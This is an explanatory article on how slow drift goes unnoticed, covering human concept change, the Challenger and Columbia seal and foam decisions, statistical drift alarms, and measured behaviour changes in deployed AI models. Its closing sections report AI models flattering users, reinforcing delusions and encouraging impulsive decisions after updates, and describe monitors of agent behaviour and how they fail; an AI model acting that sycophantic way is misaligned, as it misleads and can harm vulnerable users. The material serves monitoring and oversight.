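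People might stop mentioning unusual temperatures because they have adapted to them. To check this, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, when people no longer commented on the temperatures. This suggests that people had got used to the weather without becoming any more comfortable in it, though they may have adapted in ways that the mood of their posts doesn't capture.

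The two-to-eight-year estimate comes from cold weeks, because the results for hot weeks were less precise. It also applies only to average temperatures. Moore and colleagues point out that people may be slower to get used to floods, storms and wildfires.

### A category that widens or narrows

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested whether people change what they count as an example of something when examples become rare. In their first experiment, 21 Harvard students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the range, but for some students that share then fell in stages to 6 per cent. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. The students for whom the share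 stayed at half didn't change their judgements.

The researchers then varied the experiment:

| Experiment | Participants analysed | What was different | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 | Participants knew that blue dots would become rarer | "Blue" still widened |
| 3 | 91 | Some had instructions to stay consistent, and some of those could also win money for it | "Blue" still widened |
| 4 | 37 | For some, blue dots became rare suddenly | "Blue" widened about as much |
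| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | "Blue" narrowed |
| 6 | 48 | Faces, from unthreatening to threatening | "Threat" widened |
| 7 | 84 | Research proposals, from ethical to unethical | "Unethical" widened |

The researchers offered a $10 bonus to the five most consistent participants. On the scale of their statistical model, the effect was about 30 per cent smaller with the bonus than without any special instructions. Among participants who were told to be consistent but offered no bonus, the effect was somewhat larger than in the group without instructions.

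In the last experiment, participants acted as members of an ethics board. One borderline proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the borderline ones.

This kind of widening can hide an improvement. Suppose that in every 1,000 parts, 40 are cracked and 100 have borderline scratches, and an inspector rejects all the cracked parts and 20 of the scratched ones, for a total of 60. The factory then improves so that only 10 are cracked, but the inspector has become stricter and rejects 50 of the scratched ones. The total is still 60, so the figures show no progress. The reverse, in which faults become more common and the inspector grows more tolerant, matters more for anyone watching for slow deterioration. Only the fifth experiment tested this, with 22 students.

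Later research shows that the effect depends on whether people get feedback on their answers. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (2021), Lyu, Levari and colleagues repeated the dot experiment with 51 people online. Without feedback, the category of blue widened again as blue dots became rare. When people saw after each answer whether it was correct, the category narrowed, and they missed some dots that were plainly blue.

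Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are rarely answering "blue", suspect that they have become too strict, and relax their standard. With feedback, people learn that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious about giving that answer. Airport screeners and radiologists also tend to miss rare targets.

The widening effect is weaker in realistic tasks. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical professionals to pick out abnormal blood cells. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells as these became rarer, although the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's standard shifted much. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe similar results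 for spotting road hazards, and only a weak widening for skin lesions.

A related experiment also failed to replicate. In 2022, Sean Devine and colleagues reported that young women became more likely to call other women's bodies overweight as thin bodies became more common in the pictures they saw. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that repeats published psychology studies, tested 201 women in 2024 and found no significant effect. The organisation cautions that both studies showed participants few bodies in the range where judgements were most likely to change, so the smaller replication could easily have missed a real effect.

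Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, question whether the effect is universal, since studies have found it in judgements of women's bodies but not men's. They also report that a small neural network, trained on a sequence in which one category became rare, recognised only 61 per cent of the rare cases, the opposite of what Levari's students did. A result from such a small network is weak evidence about modern AI models, but it shows that an automated judge can have a different bias from people's.

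In all these experiments, the change took place within a single session. The experiments show that people's categories can shift without their noticing, but not how far a category shifts over years of work in which colleagues, written definitions and occasional disasters may keep it from changing.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped from a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, made the boosters in sections and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, one behind the other. Putty was supposed to keep the hot gas from reaching either ring, so the designers expected no heat damage to them.

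A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident and reported that June. It traced the problem back to the second shuttle flight:

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eroded an O-ring 0.28 inches thick by 0.053 inches | Blamed the putty and kept flying |
| December 1982 | The second ring might not seal if the first failed | Listed the joint as having no reliable backup, then waived the rule that required one |
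| February 1984 | Gas had eroded rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted it because a ring had sealed in a test with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | After a launch at 53°F (12°C), gas had got past the first ring in two joints | Noted that cold made this more likely, but called the condition acceptable |
| April 1985 | One first ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the ring behind it was damaged too | Restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight |

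The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions that led to the Challenger disaster for her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the common explanation that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to keep to the schedule, and that following the rules was part of the problem. Each time engineers saw a sign of danger, they officially recorded it as an added risk, studied it, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle then flew and came back safely, which seemed to confirm their conclusion. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance.

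The engineers accepted more damage with each review. At first they accepted none, then some erosion of the first ring, then gas getting past the first ring as long as the second one held. They judged new damage against the limits they had accepted at earlier reviews rather than against the original design, which would have been a better reference.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticised the reasoning behind those limits. NASA had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman replied that the rings weren't designed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong and that nobody fully understood it. The commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk apparently because they "got away with it last time".

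The evening before the launch, with very cold weather expected, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged them, and after about half an hour of private discussion Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. According to Vaughan, the engineers' case looked weak by NASA's usual standards because they couldn't calculate how much the cold mattered, and because gas had also got past a ring on a launch at 75°F (24°C). The shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than any earlier launch.

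NASA had data that would have strengthened the engineers' case. The discussion had focused on the flights with damaged rings, and those flights had taken place in both warm and cold weather. When the commission added the flights without damage, it found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F (16°C) or above had damaged rings, whereas every colder launch did.

A second disaster followed the same pattern in 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could hit the shuttle. Investigators found that foam had come loose on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions with usable pictures, and that NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

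### Practical drift and the limit of safe work

NASA's engineers changed their standard in formal meetings, but everyday practice can also move away from the rules without one. On 14 April 1994, two US fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Scott Snook, a former army officer, examined the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000) and used the term "practical drift" for the gradual separation of local practice from written procedure.

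The rules required fighters to check the area for enemy aircraft before anyone else flew in, but over three years of mostly quiet operations, helicopter crews had got used to going in earlier. Once inside, they kept using an identification code and a radio frequency meant for outside the area. Each group's habits worked well from day to day because the groups rarely depended on one another. The fighter pilots still assumed that everyone else was following the written rules, so when they met two helicopters that didn't answer their signal correctly, they mistook them for Iraqi helicopters.

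In a 1997 paper, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation of why practice moves in this direction. He pictured work as having three limits. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond the first, people can't manage the workload beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier methods to avoid overload. Both pressures move work towards the limit of safety.

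People get constant feedback on how much money and effort they spend, but the limit of safe operation is hard to see until someone crosses it. Rasmussen thought that backup defences make this worse. If a plant has three safeguards and workers skip one, nothing happens, because the other two still work. Another team may be skipping a different safeguard at the same time, and neither team can see that only one is left.

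Rasmussen's model is a diagram without measured quantities, so it can't predict how fast an organisation will drift or where its safety limit lies. His practical advice is more useful. He thought campaigns urging people to be careful work only while they last, and that it would be better to make the limit visible and teach people to cope near it.

### The problem of hindsight

Vaughan, Snook and the accident investigators all knew the outcome of the events they studied. Once a shuttle has exploded, the memos about O-rings stand out from thousands of others about parts that never failed. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more likely than people who don't know it, and are mostly unaware that the knowledge has influenced them. Vaughan knew about this problem and tried to reconstruct what the engineers could have known at each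 point. In her account, the signals were mixed, weak or so frequent that they had become routine.

Even careful reconstructions can mislead if investigators study only the organisations that had accidents. Suppose 80 of 100 organisations have drifted from their written procedures, and five of the 100 have a serious accident. If four of those five had drifted, an investigator who studied only the accidents would find drift in 80 per cent of them and might well blame it. But 76 of the other 95 organisations had drifted too, which is also 80 per cent. Drift makes no difference to the risk in this example, and nobody could discover that from accident reports alone, however good they were.

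Some departures from procedure make work safer, because the people doing the job may know something the rule's writers didn't. A history of a disaster is unlikely to mention such departures.

Two kinds of evidence avoid this problem. Many airlines place trained observers in the cockpit on ordinary flights to record errors and departures from procedure, so they can measure drift before an accident happens. Experiments can also test parts of Vaughan's account. In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to judge the manager of an imaginary space mission. Participants gave similar ratings to a manager whose mission had escaped disaster only by luck and one whose mission had simply succeeded. This supports Vaughan's claim that people read a lucky escape as a success, but it doesn't show how often organisations drift or how often drift ends in an accident.

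### What helps people see slow change

The way data is presented can affect how large the impact of a slow change seems. In 2025 Grace Liu and colleagues published experiments in which 799 people saw evidence of warming in a town. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures, and others saw whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both reflected the same warming trend, but people who saw the yes-or-no lake data rated the impact of climate change higher, by 0.4 standard deviations on average. This modest difference appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment.

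Follow-up experiments suggest that the yes-or-no version made the change more striking partly because people who saw it tended to think the climate had shifted suddenly, although the trend was gradual. The experiments measured how serious the change seemed, not how accurately people could detect it. A yes-or-no measure can also hide a change until it reaches the threshold. If a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero, a rise from −5 to −1 degrees won't show up in a record of whether it froze. Someone monitoring a slow change would do better to keep the continuous record and choose a meaningful threshold in advance, as in a control chart.

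People also need to look at the uneventful cases. The *Challenger* data became much clearer once the commission included the flights with undamaged rings, which took no new measurements. For shifting baselines, old records can provide a comparison that memory can't, provided somebody looks at them. A fishery's catch books from the 1920s, for example, give each new generation the same baseline.

Lyu and colleagues discuss keeping a category steady by mixing cases with known answers into an expert's ordinary work and giving feedback on those cases. This would show the expert, or a supervisor, that the standard had moved. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of searching with many targets and immediate feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. But known cases add to the workload, and in 2021 Lyu and colleagues didn't yet know how well feedback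 works when it covers only some of a person's decisions.

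## How slow drift can be detected statistically

Giving an expert known cases can show whether their standard has moved. A team can test a program or an AI model the same way, by running the same inputs through each version and comparing the outcomes. The team still has to decide which earlier version to compare with and how large a difference should raise an alarm.

### Counting changed outcomes

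Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure for systems built on language models. They sort the system's responses into a few outcomes, such as answering, declining to answer, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The disagreement between two consecutive versions is the share of requests on which their outcomes differ:

D(t, t+1) = share of test requests x for which gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)

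Here gₜ(x) is version t's outcome for request x. If an update changes 20 outcomes in 1,000, D is 2 per cent.

This is a stepwise comparison. For a cumulative one, a team compares the latest version, n, with the reference version, numbered 0. If a request's outcome differs between those two, it must have changed at least once along the way, so the total can't exceed the sum of the steps:

D(0, n) ≤ D(0, 1) + D(1, 2) + … + D(n−1, n)

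If each of twenty releases changes 2 per cent of outcomes, the last may differ from the original version on anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of them. The total is 40 per cent if every release affects different requests, and zero if every second release undoes the one before. If there are only two possible outcomes and each release flips a random 2 per cent, about 28 per cent will differ at the end. Comparing each release with the previous one gives 2 per cent in all three cases. The team can tell the cases apart by comparing the last release's outcomes with the original version's, provided it kept them.

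A stepwise figure of 2 per cent may also be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which unchanged models gave different answers when retested 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of the time.

The measure misses changes in the content of an answer. If a shop's assistant used to tell customers they had 30 days to return goods and now tells them 14, D is zero because it answered both times. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual, so it doesn't report how the measure performs on a real system.

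### Three rules for raising an alarm

Factories use control charts to decide when a measurement has moved far enough to investigate. The charts need a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, calculated from a reference period when the process was stable. Each later measurement xₜ is converted to yₜ = (xₜ − μ)/σ, its distance from the reference mean in standard deviations.

The three-sigma rule raises an alarm when a single score is more than three standard deviations from the mean, or |yₜ| > 3. It does not use earlier scores, so ten in a row at 2 would not trigger an alarm.

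The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the deviations:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

The sum starts at zero and raises an alarm when it passes a level h. Subtracting the allowance k at each step keeps small random deviations from piling up. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long run of low scores can't cancel a later rise. A second sum, with the sign of y reversed, detects falls. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to statistics software, recommends the method for gradual drift without a sudden shift.

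The exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives recent scores more weight:

zₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)zₜ₋₁

With λ at 0.2, the latest score has 20 per cent of the weight, the one before it 16 per cent, and the one before that 12.8 per cent. The average starts at zero and raises an alarm when it is further from zero than

L × √( λ/(2 − λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ] )

where L sets how wide the limits are. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, uses 2.938 for L when λ is 0.2, and the limit then soon settles at about 0.98.

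Suppose a model's mean score rises by 0.1 standard deviations with each release and there is no noise. The CUSUM has an allowance of 0.5 and an alarm level of 5.

| Release | Change since last release | Distance from reference | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.64 |
| 14 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 4.5 | 1.02 (alarm) |
| 15 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) | 1.11 |
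| 30 | 0.1 | 3.0 (limit reached) | 32.5 | 2.60 |

The weighted average signals drift at release 14 and the cumulative sum at release 15, while the score itself doesn't reach the three-sigma limit until release 30. Comparing each release with the previous one shows a change of only 0.1 standard deviations every time. With ordinary noise, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of a single score, so a step of 0.1 would be too small to notice.

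With noise, the three-sigma rule can signal earlier than the table shows, because a single unusually high score can trigger it. If the noise follows a bell curve, the rule has about an even chance of signalling by release 19. An early alarm is partly luck, and the next score may well fall back inside the limits.

A CUSUM alarm can also lead the team to underestimate how large the drift is and how long it has lasted. The textbook formula estimates the new mean by dividing the sum by the number of releases since it was last zero, then adding k. At release 15 that gives 5.5/10 + 0.5, or 1.05 standard deviations, when the true distance is 1.5. The formula assumes a sudden shift, and here it would date that shift to release 6, although the drift began with the first release.

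### The price in false alarms

Any of these rules will eventually raise an alarm when nothing has changed. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes the general form: calculate a statistic from the scores so far and stop the first time it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches real changes sooner but produces more false alarms. The textbook gives the average number of scores before an alarm, for a process that is stable or has made one lasting jump:

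| Size of the jump, in standard deviations | Three-sigma | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | EWMA (λ = 0.2, L = 2.938) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so any alarm is false | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

CUSUM and EWMA charts detect small shifts about four times as fast as a three-sigma chart, with fewer false alarms. They are slightly slower to detect large shifts, so some engineers run a CUSUM chart and a three-sigma chart together.

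An average of 370 scores between false alarms still leaves a 24 per cent chance of one within the first hundred scores. A team that checks 100 different measures every day with the three-sigma rule should expect a false alarm about every four days. If the team responds by adjusting a stable system, it adds variation. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this kind of adjustment tampering.

These figures also hold only if the team knows the true mean and standard deviation, but in practice it has to estimate them. With the usual amount of factory data, the estimated standard deviation is less than 90 per cent of the true one about a tenth of the time. At exactly 90 per cent, the three-sigma limits become 2.7-sigma limits, and false alarms come every 144 scores on average instead of every 370. The textbook's remedy is to widen the limits. In its example with 100 reference scores, raising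 L from 2.938 to 3.384 gives 90 per cent confidence that false alarms will be at least 465 scores apart on average.

The textbook figures assume that each score is independent of the last, but Xie points out that in conversations with language models, later turns depend on earlier ones. An alarm rule that works on one model also evidently needs checking again on the next. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers tuned alarm rules on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. A simpler threshold rule on another measure caught 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations that weren't drifting.

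### Choosing and renewing the reference version

All three rules fail to detect slow drift if the team moves the reference after every release. In the worked case, y would then be 0.1 each time, below the allowance of 0.5, so the CUSUM would never rise above zero.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a regulator that approves updates by automatic test. An update could pass if it was better on sensitivity or specificity and no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. In one simulation, each version the maker proposed was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. The table gives the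 average sensitivity of the last approved version. Specificity changed in much the same way.

| Each proposal had to pass against | Proposals that gradually worsen | Proposals that improve, then fall and rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the first version stays) | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

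In the first simulation, the product lost about seven points of performance when each update was compared with the last approved version, even though every approved update had passed its test. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Comparing with a fixed reference failed in the second simulation because it protected only the product's starting performance. Once the product had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original.

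Comparing with every approved version did well in both simulations, because small losses couldn't add up over a chain of updates and each improvement raised the standard for later versions. Feng and colleagues used stricter statistical tests for this policy, so comparing with only the last approved version did slightly better in the second simulation. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that the stricter policy's guarantee depends on a stable patient population. When Feng and colleagues simulated a population that changed so much that the better version kept becoming the worse one, the policy averaged 68.7 per cent sensitivity, compared with 71.2 per cent for keeping the first version. The policies they designed to limit errors can't limit them indefinitely without a large loss in average performance, and they suggest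 that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years.

Another of their policies has a sensible rule for updating a reference. A new version replaces the benchmark only if tests show that it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If the tests are right, the benchmark can only improve, unlike the FDA's reference for an altered device.

A team sometimes has to replace its reference because a supplier has replaced the underlying model. *Recursive Governance* (2026) discusses monitors that compare an AI agent's reasoning with a stored record of normal behaviour. A new model can make that record meaningless, so the paper proposes suspending the agent, discarding the record, validating the agent again and building a new record before the agent returns to work. This avoids a flood of false alarms, but the new model's habits will then count as normal. The team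 should also keep the old model's outcomes on a fixed set of requests, or it will have no way to compare the two models.

### Faults in the measurements

A measuring tool can change while the system it measures stays the same. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) reports that teams most commonly monitor language models by scoring their outputs, often with another language model as the judge. If the judge becomes stricter, the scores fall even though the outputs are no worse.

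A model used as a judge can change without notice, as may have happened in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026). The paper reports running the same experiment eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June, with GPT-4o as the judge under the same dated model name. The effect being studied averaged 1.176 in May and was zero in every June run. The paper concludes that OpenAI had silently updated the model, but this is a single case and the update is unconfirmed. A team can test for such changes by keeping a few hundred old outputs and having the judge score them again before each round. Since the outputs are fixed, any shift in their scores comes from the judge or from noise.

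Averages can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 coding questions and 90 of 100 medical questions correctly, and after an update the two numbers swap. Its average is still 85 per cent, but at least 20 of the 200 results have changed, which a question-by-question comparison would show. In a small manual test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that database and login functions stayed stable between versions while tasks requiring structured data often failed in new ways, a difference that a single correctness score could hide.

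Keeping a separate chart for each type of task helps, but it produces more false alarms. A chart of the spread of scores can also help. In a textbook simulation, the mean stayed at 50 while the standard deviation rose from 5 to 7.5. The chart of the spread raised an alarm at the second score, while the chart of the mean raised none in fifteen scores.

A test set can also go out of date as users start to ask different things, which is a kind of policy drift. Say a model is right 95 per cent of the time on familiar questions and 70 per cent on a new kind. If the new kind grows from 5 to 40 per cent of what users ask, real accuracy falls from about 94 to 85 per cent, but a test set of familiar questions still gives 95. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. When the fresh score drops, running the reference version on the same fresh questions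 shows whether the model or the questions changed, if that version is still available.

The reference period may already contain drift. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, performance began to decline on the first turn of a conversation, so the turns meant to define normal behaviour already included the decline. If a score starts at 80 and loses a point every turn, and the first ten turns are the reference period, the reference mean is 75.5 and the decline alone produces a standard deviation of about 3. The lower three-sigma limit is then 66.4, so the alarm comes at turn 15, when the score has already lost 14 points. Plotting the reference period before using it would have shown the decline.

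### Deciding whether a change is good

D is the same whether outcomes improve or worsen. An update that changes 20 outcomes in 1,000 may have turned 20 needless refusals into useful answers or 20 justified refusals into harmful ones. Abbas and colleagues say that a nonzero value is not itself a failure but identifies the requests somebody should inspect.

A control chart shows the direction of a change, but the direction may be hard to interpret. A rising refusal rate could mean that the model has become overcautious or that more people are making dangerous requests. Even a rising quality score could come from a more lenient judge. To find out, someone has to read the changed cases and compare them with a written standard, because the reader's own sense of what is acceptable may also have drifted.

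Xie lists several responses to an alarm, including recalibration, human review and suspending a feature. Recalibrating first is risky because a team can adopt the new level as normal without deciding whether it is acceptable, which stops the alarm without correcting the drift.

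## What has been measured about change in deployed AI models

An alarm shows that a model's answers have changed, but not why. When a business uses an AI model over the internet, the developer may have trained new weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and released them under the old name. The company running the model may also have kept the same weights but changed its software, its hardware or how much the model reasons before answering. Or the business may have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples the business supplies.

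Answers also vary when nothing has changed. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts to two small models many times, with the randomness setting at zero. The number of distinct answers was 24 per cent of the number of runs for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and 9 per cent for one of Meta's Llama models. The answers mostly used the same words, so many of the differences were probably trivial. A monitor that checked for identical text would still have reported them all as change.

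### The 2023 ChatGPT comparison

The best-known study of behavioural drift, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Both models are now long out of date. OpenAI had labelled the versions by date, so the study shows how much an update can change a model's behaviour, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI hid an update.

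| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether a number was prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that passed its tests exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrote code that passed once the surrounding text was removed | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| Answered opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered sensitive questions | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

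The two rows on code show opposite changes. The June version wrapped its code in marks that make it display neatly in a chat window but aren't valid code, so the first test counted good programs as failures. The change still mattered to anyone whose software ran GPT-4's output directly, but it didn't mean GPT-4 had become worse at programming.

The prime number test had a similar problem. The paper's first version used only prime numbers and reported that accuracy had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that accuracy would fall just as far if the model had merely switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime". Chen and colleagues then added 500 non-prime numbers, which gave the figures in the table. The June version of the model answered "not prime" 98.7 per cent of the time, so it scored about 50 per cent while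 barely distinguishing primes from non-primes.

Some of the decline remained on the fairer test, and the length of the answers suggests why. When asked to work step by step, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters in March and about four in June. Without that request, even the March version scored only 59.6 per cent. So the update seems mainly to have stopped GPT-4 from working through the problem when asked.

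On the medical exam, the models' average scores changed much less than their individual answers. GPT-4's score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2 per cent of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's score fell by less than a point, while 27.9 per cent of its answers changed. Chen and colleagues also ran a simple null test on the opinion survey by measuring how often each version's answers differed between repeated runs. The rates were 2.8 and 7.0 per cent for the two versions of GPT-3.5, far below the 27 per cent of answers that changed between March and June.

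### Changes under a fixed name

OpenAI gives programmers access to the model behind ChatGPT under the name gpt-5-chat-latest, which always points to the newest version. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested it in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. Another AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns. GPT-5 then graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. In August 2025 harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, but in October the ratio was roughly reversed.

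The comparison uses 14 opening prompts, and the August figures came from an earlier project, so a difference in how people ran the two tests could have contributed. But GPT-4o scored roughly the same in August and October under the same procedure, which makes that less likely. OpenAI had probably changed the model or its settings, which the word "latest" in the model's name allows. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that safety benchmarking is "practically for naught" if the model can change the next day. That goes too far, because many developers also sell dated versions that are supposed to stay the same.

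A model can also behave differently depending on how it is accessed, which is a problem for any outside monitor. In the same study, GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often on the ChatGPT website as through the programming interface, although OpenAI's documentation presents the two as the same model. Most researchers test through the programming interface because it is cheaper, so they may be tracking behaviour that ordinary users never see.

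The evidence of change under a dated model name is weaker. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, the GPT-4o judge seemed to change between May and June 2026, but all the runs went through a reseller. When the researcher repeated the experiment through a different reseller on 27 June, the effect that had vanished returned at about its May strength. OpenAI could have changed the model and then changed it back, but a fault at the first reseller would also explain the result. The exact zeros in all eight earlier June runs are suspicious too, because the experiment involves random choices that should produce some variation. The paper also contradicts itself on whether anyone repeated the test through OpenAI's own service.

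### Moral values from one edition to the next

Other studies compare versions that developers released under different names. M. Z. Naser's *Tracing moral value drift across large language model generations* (2026) tracked moral values across released versions of 14 models, according to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. *The Moving Target* examined three successive generations of four open model families on five tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed from one generation to the next by much more than chance would produce. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, found stable moral profiles on six platforms, with a few exceptions.

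These comparisons help people decide whether to move to a new edition, but they can't show that a model changed while its name stayed the same. Measured values also depend on how the researcher asks. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations, varying whether the question was "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?" and which answer came first. Every configuration favoured some answers for reasons unrelated to the dilemma, such as the answer's wording or position. Changing the amount of reasoning altered these biases but didn't remove them. A simple questionnaire could therefore appear to show a change in values when the new edition only has a weaker bias towards the word "no".

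### Watching 189 endpoints

Repeating a long questionnaire every hour is expensive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found a cheaper signal in the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating how probable every possible token is before picking one. Some services report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. Most changes to a model slightly alter all the probabilities, so a change can show up there long before it alters the chosen token.

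Their method sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate from one request to the next, partly because the provider's computers handle many requests together. So the researchers collect several replies from each of two periods, average each token's log probability within each period, and calculate

S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

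If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the first period and −0.5, −1.5 and −2.4 in the second, the absolute differences are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and S is 0.3. To test whether chance could explain that value, the researchers shuffle the replies between the two periods many times and count how often S is at least 0.3.

In laboratory tests on five open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for repeating a set of 100 multiple-choice questions.

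Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies offer particular models, for more than four months in 2025. They compared each day's 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means token probabilities had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter said it made changes regularly.

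Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is partly because companies that host such models ran most of the endpoints. The endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, which seem to have served proprietary models, made up about a quarter of the monitoring time. If changes had been equally likely everywhere, those endpoints would have had about ten, but they had three. Hosting practices may explain the rest of the difference, because many companies can run the same open model, and each chooses its own software and may compress the weights to save money. The study didn't test this.

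The alarms don't show whether a change mattered to users. One of them probably reflected a superficial change in how the software converts tokens to text, since the probabilities stayed the same. The monitor could also miss gradual drift, because it compares neighbouring days. If the log probabilities drifted by 0.05 a day, they would be 5 points from their starting values after a hundred days, but S would never come near 1.0. The researchers suggest trying CUSUM charts.

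This method cannot be used on many models, because only 23 per cent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, returned log probabilities. Even a perfect record of the weights would miss changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

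### What two developers found afterwards

An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 caused GPT-4o to flatter users, confirm their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which the company published on 2 May, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including new ways of using feedback and memory, and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes may have tipped the model into this sycophancy.

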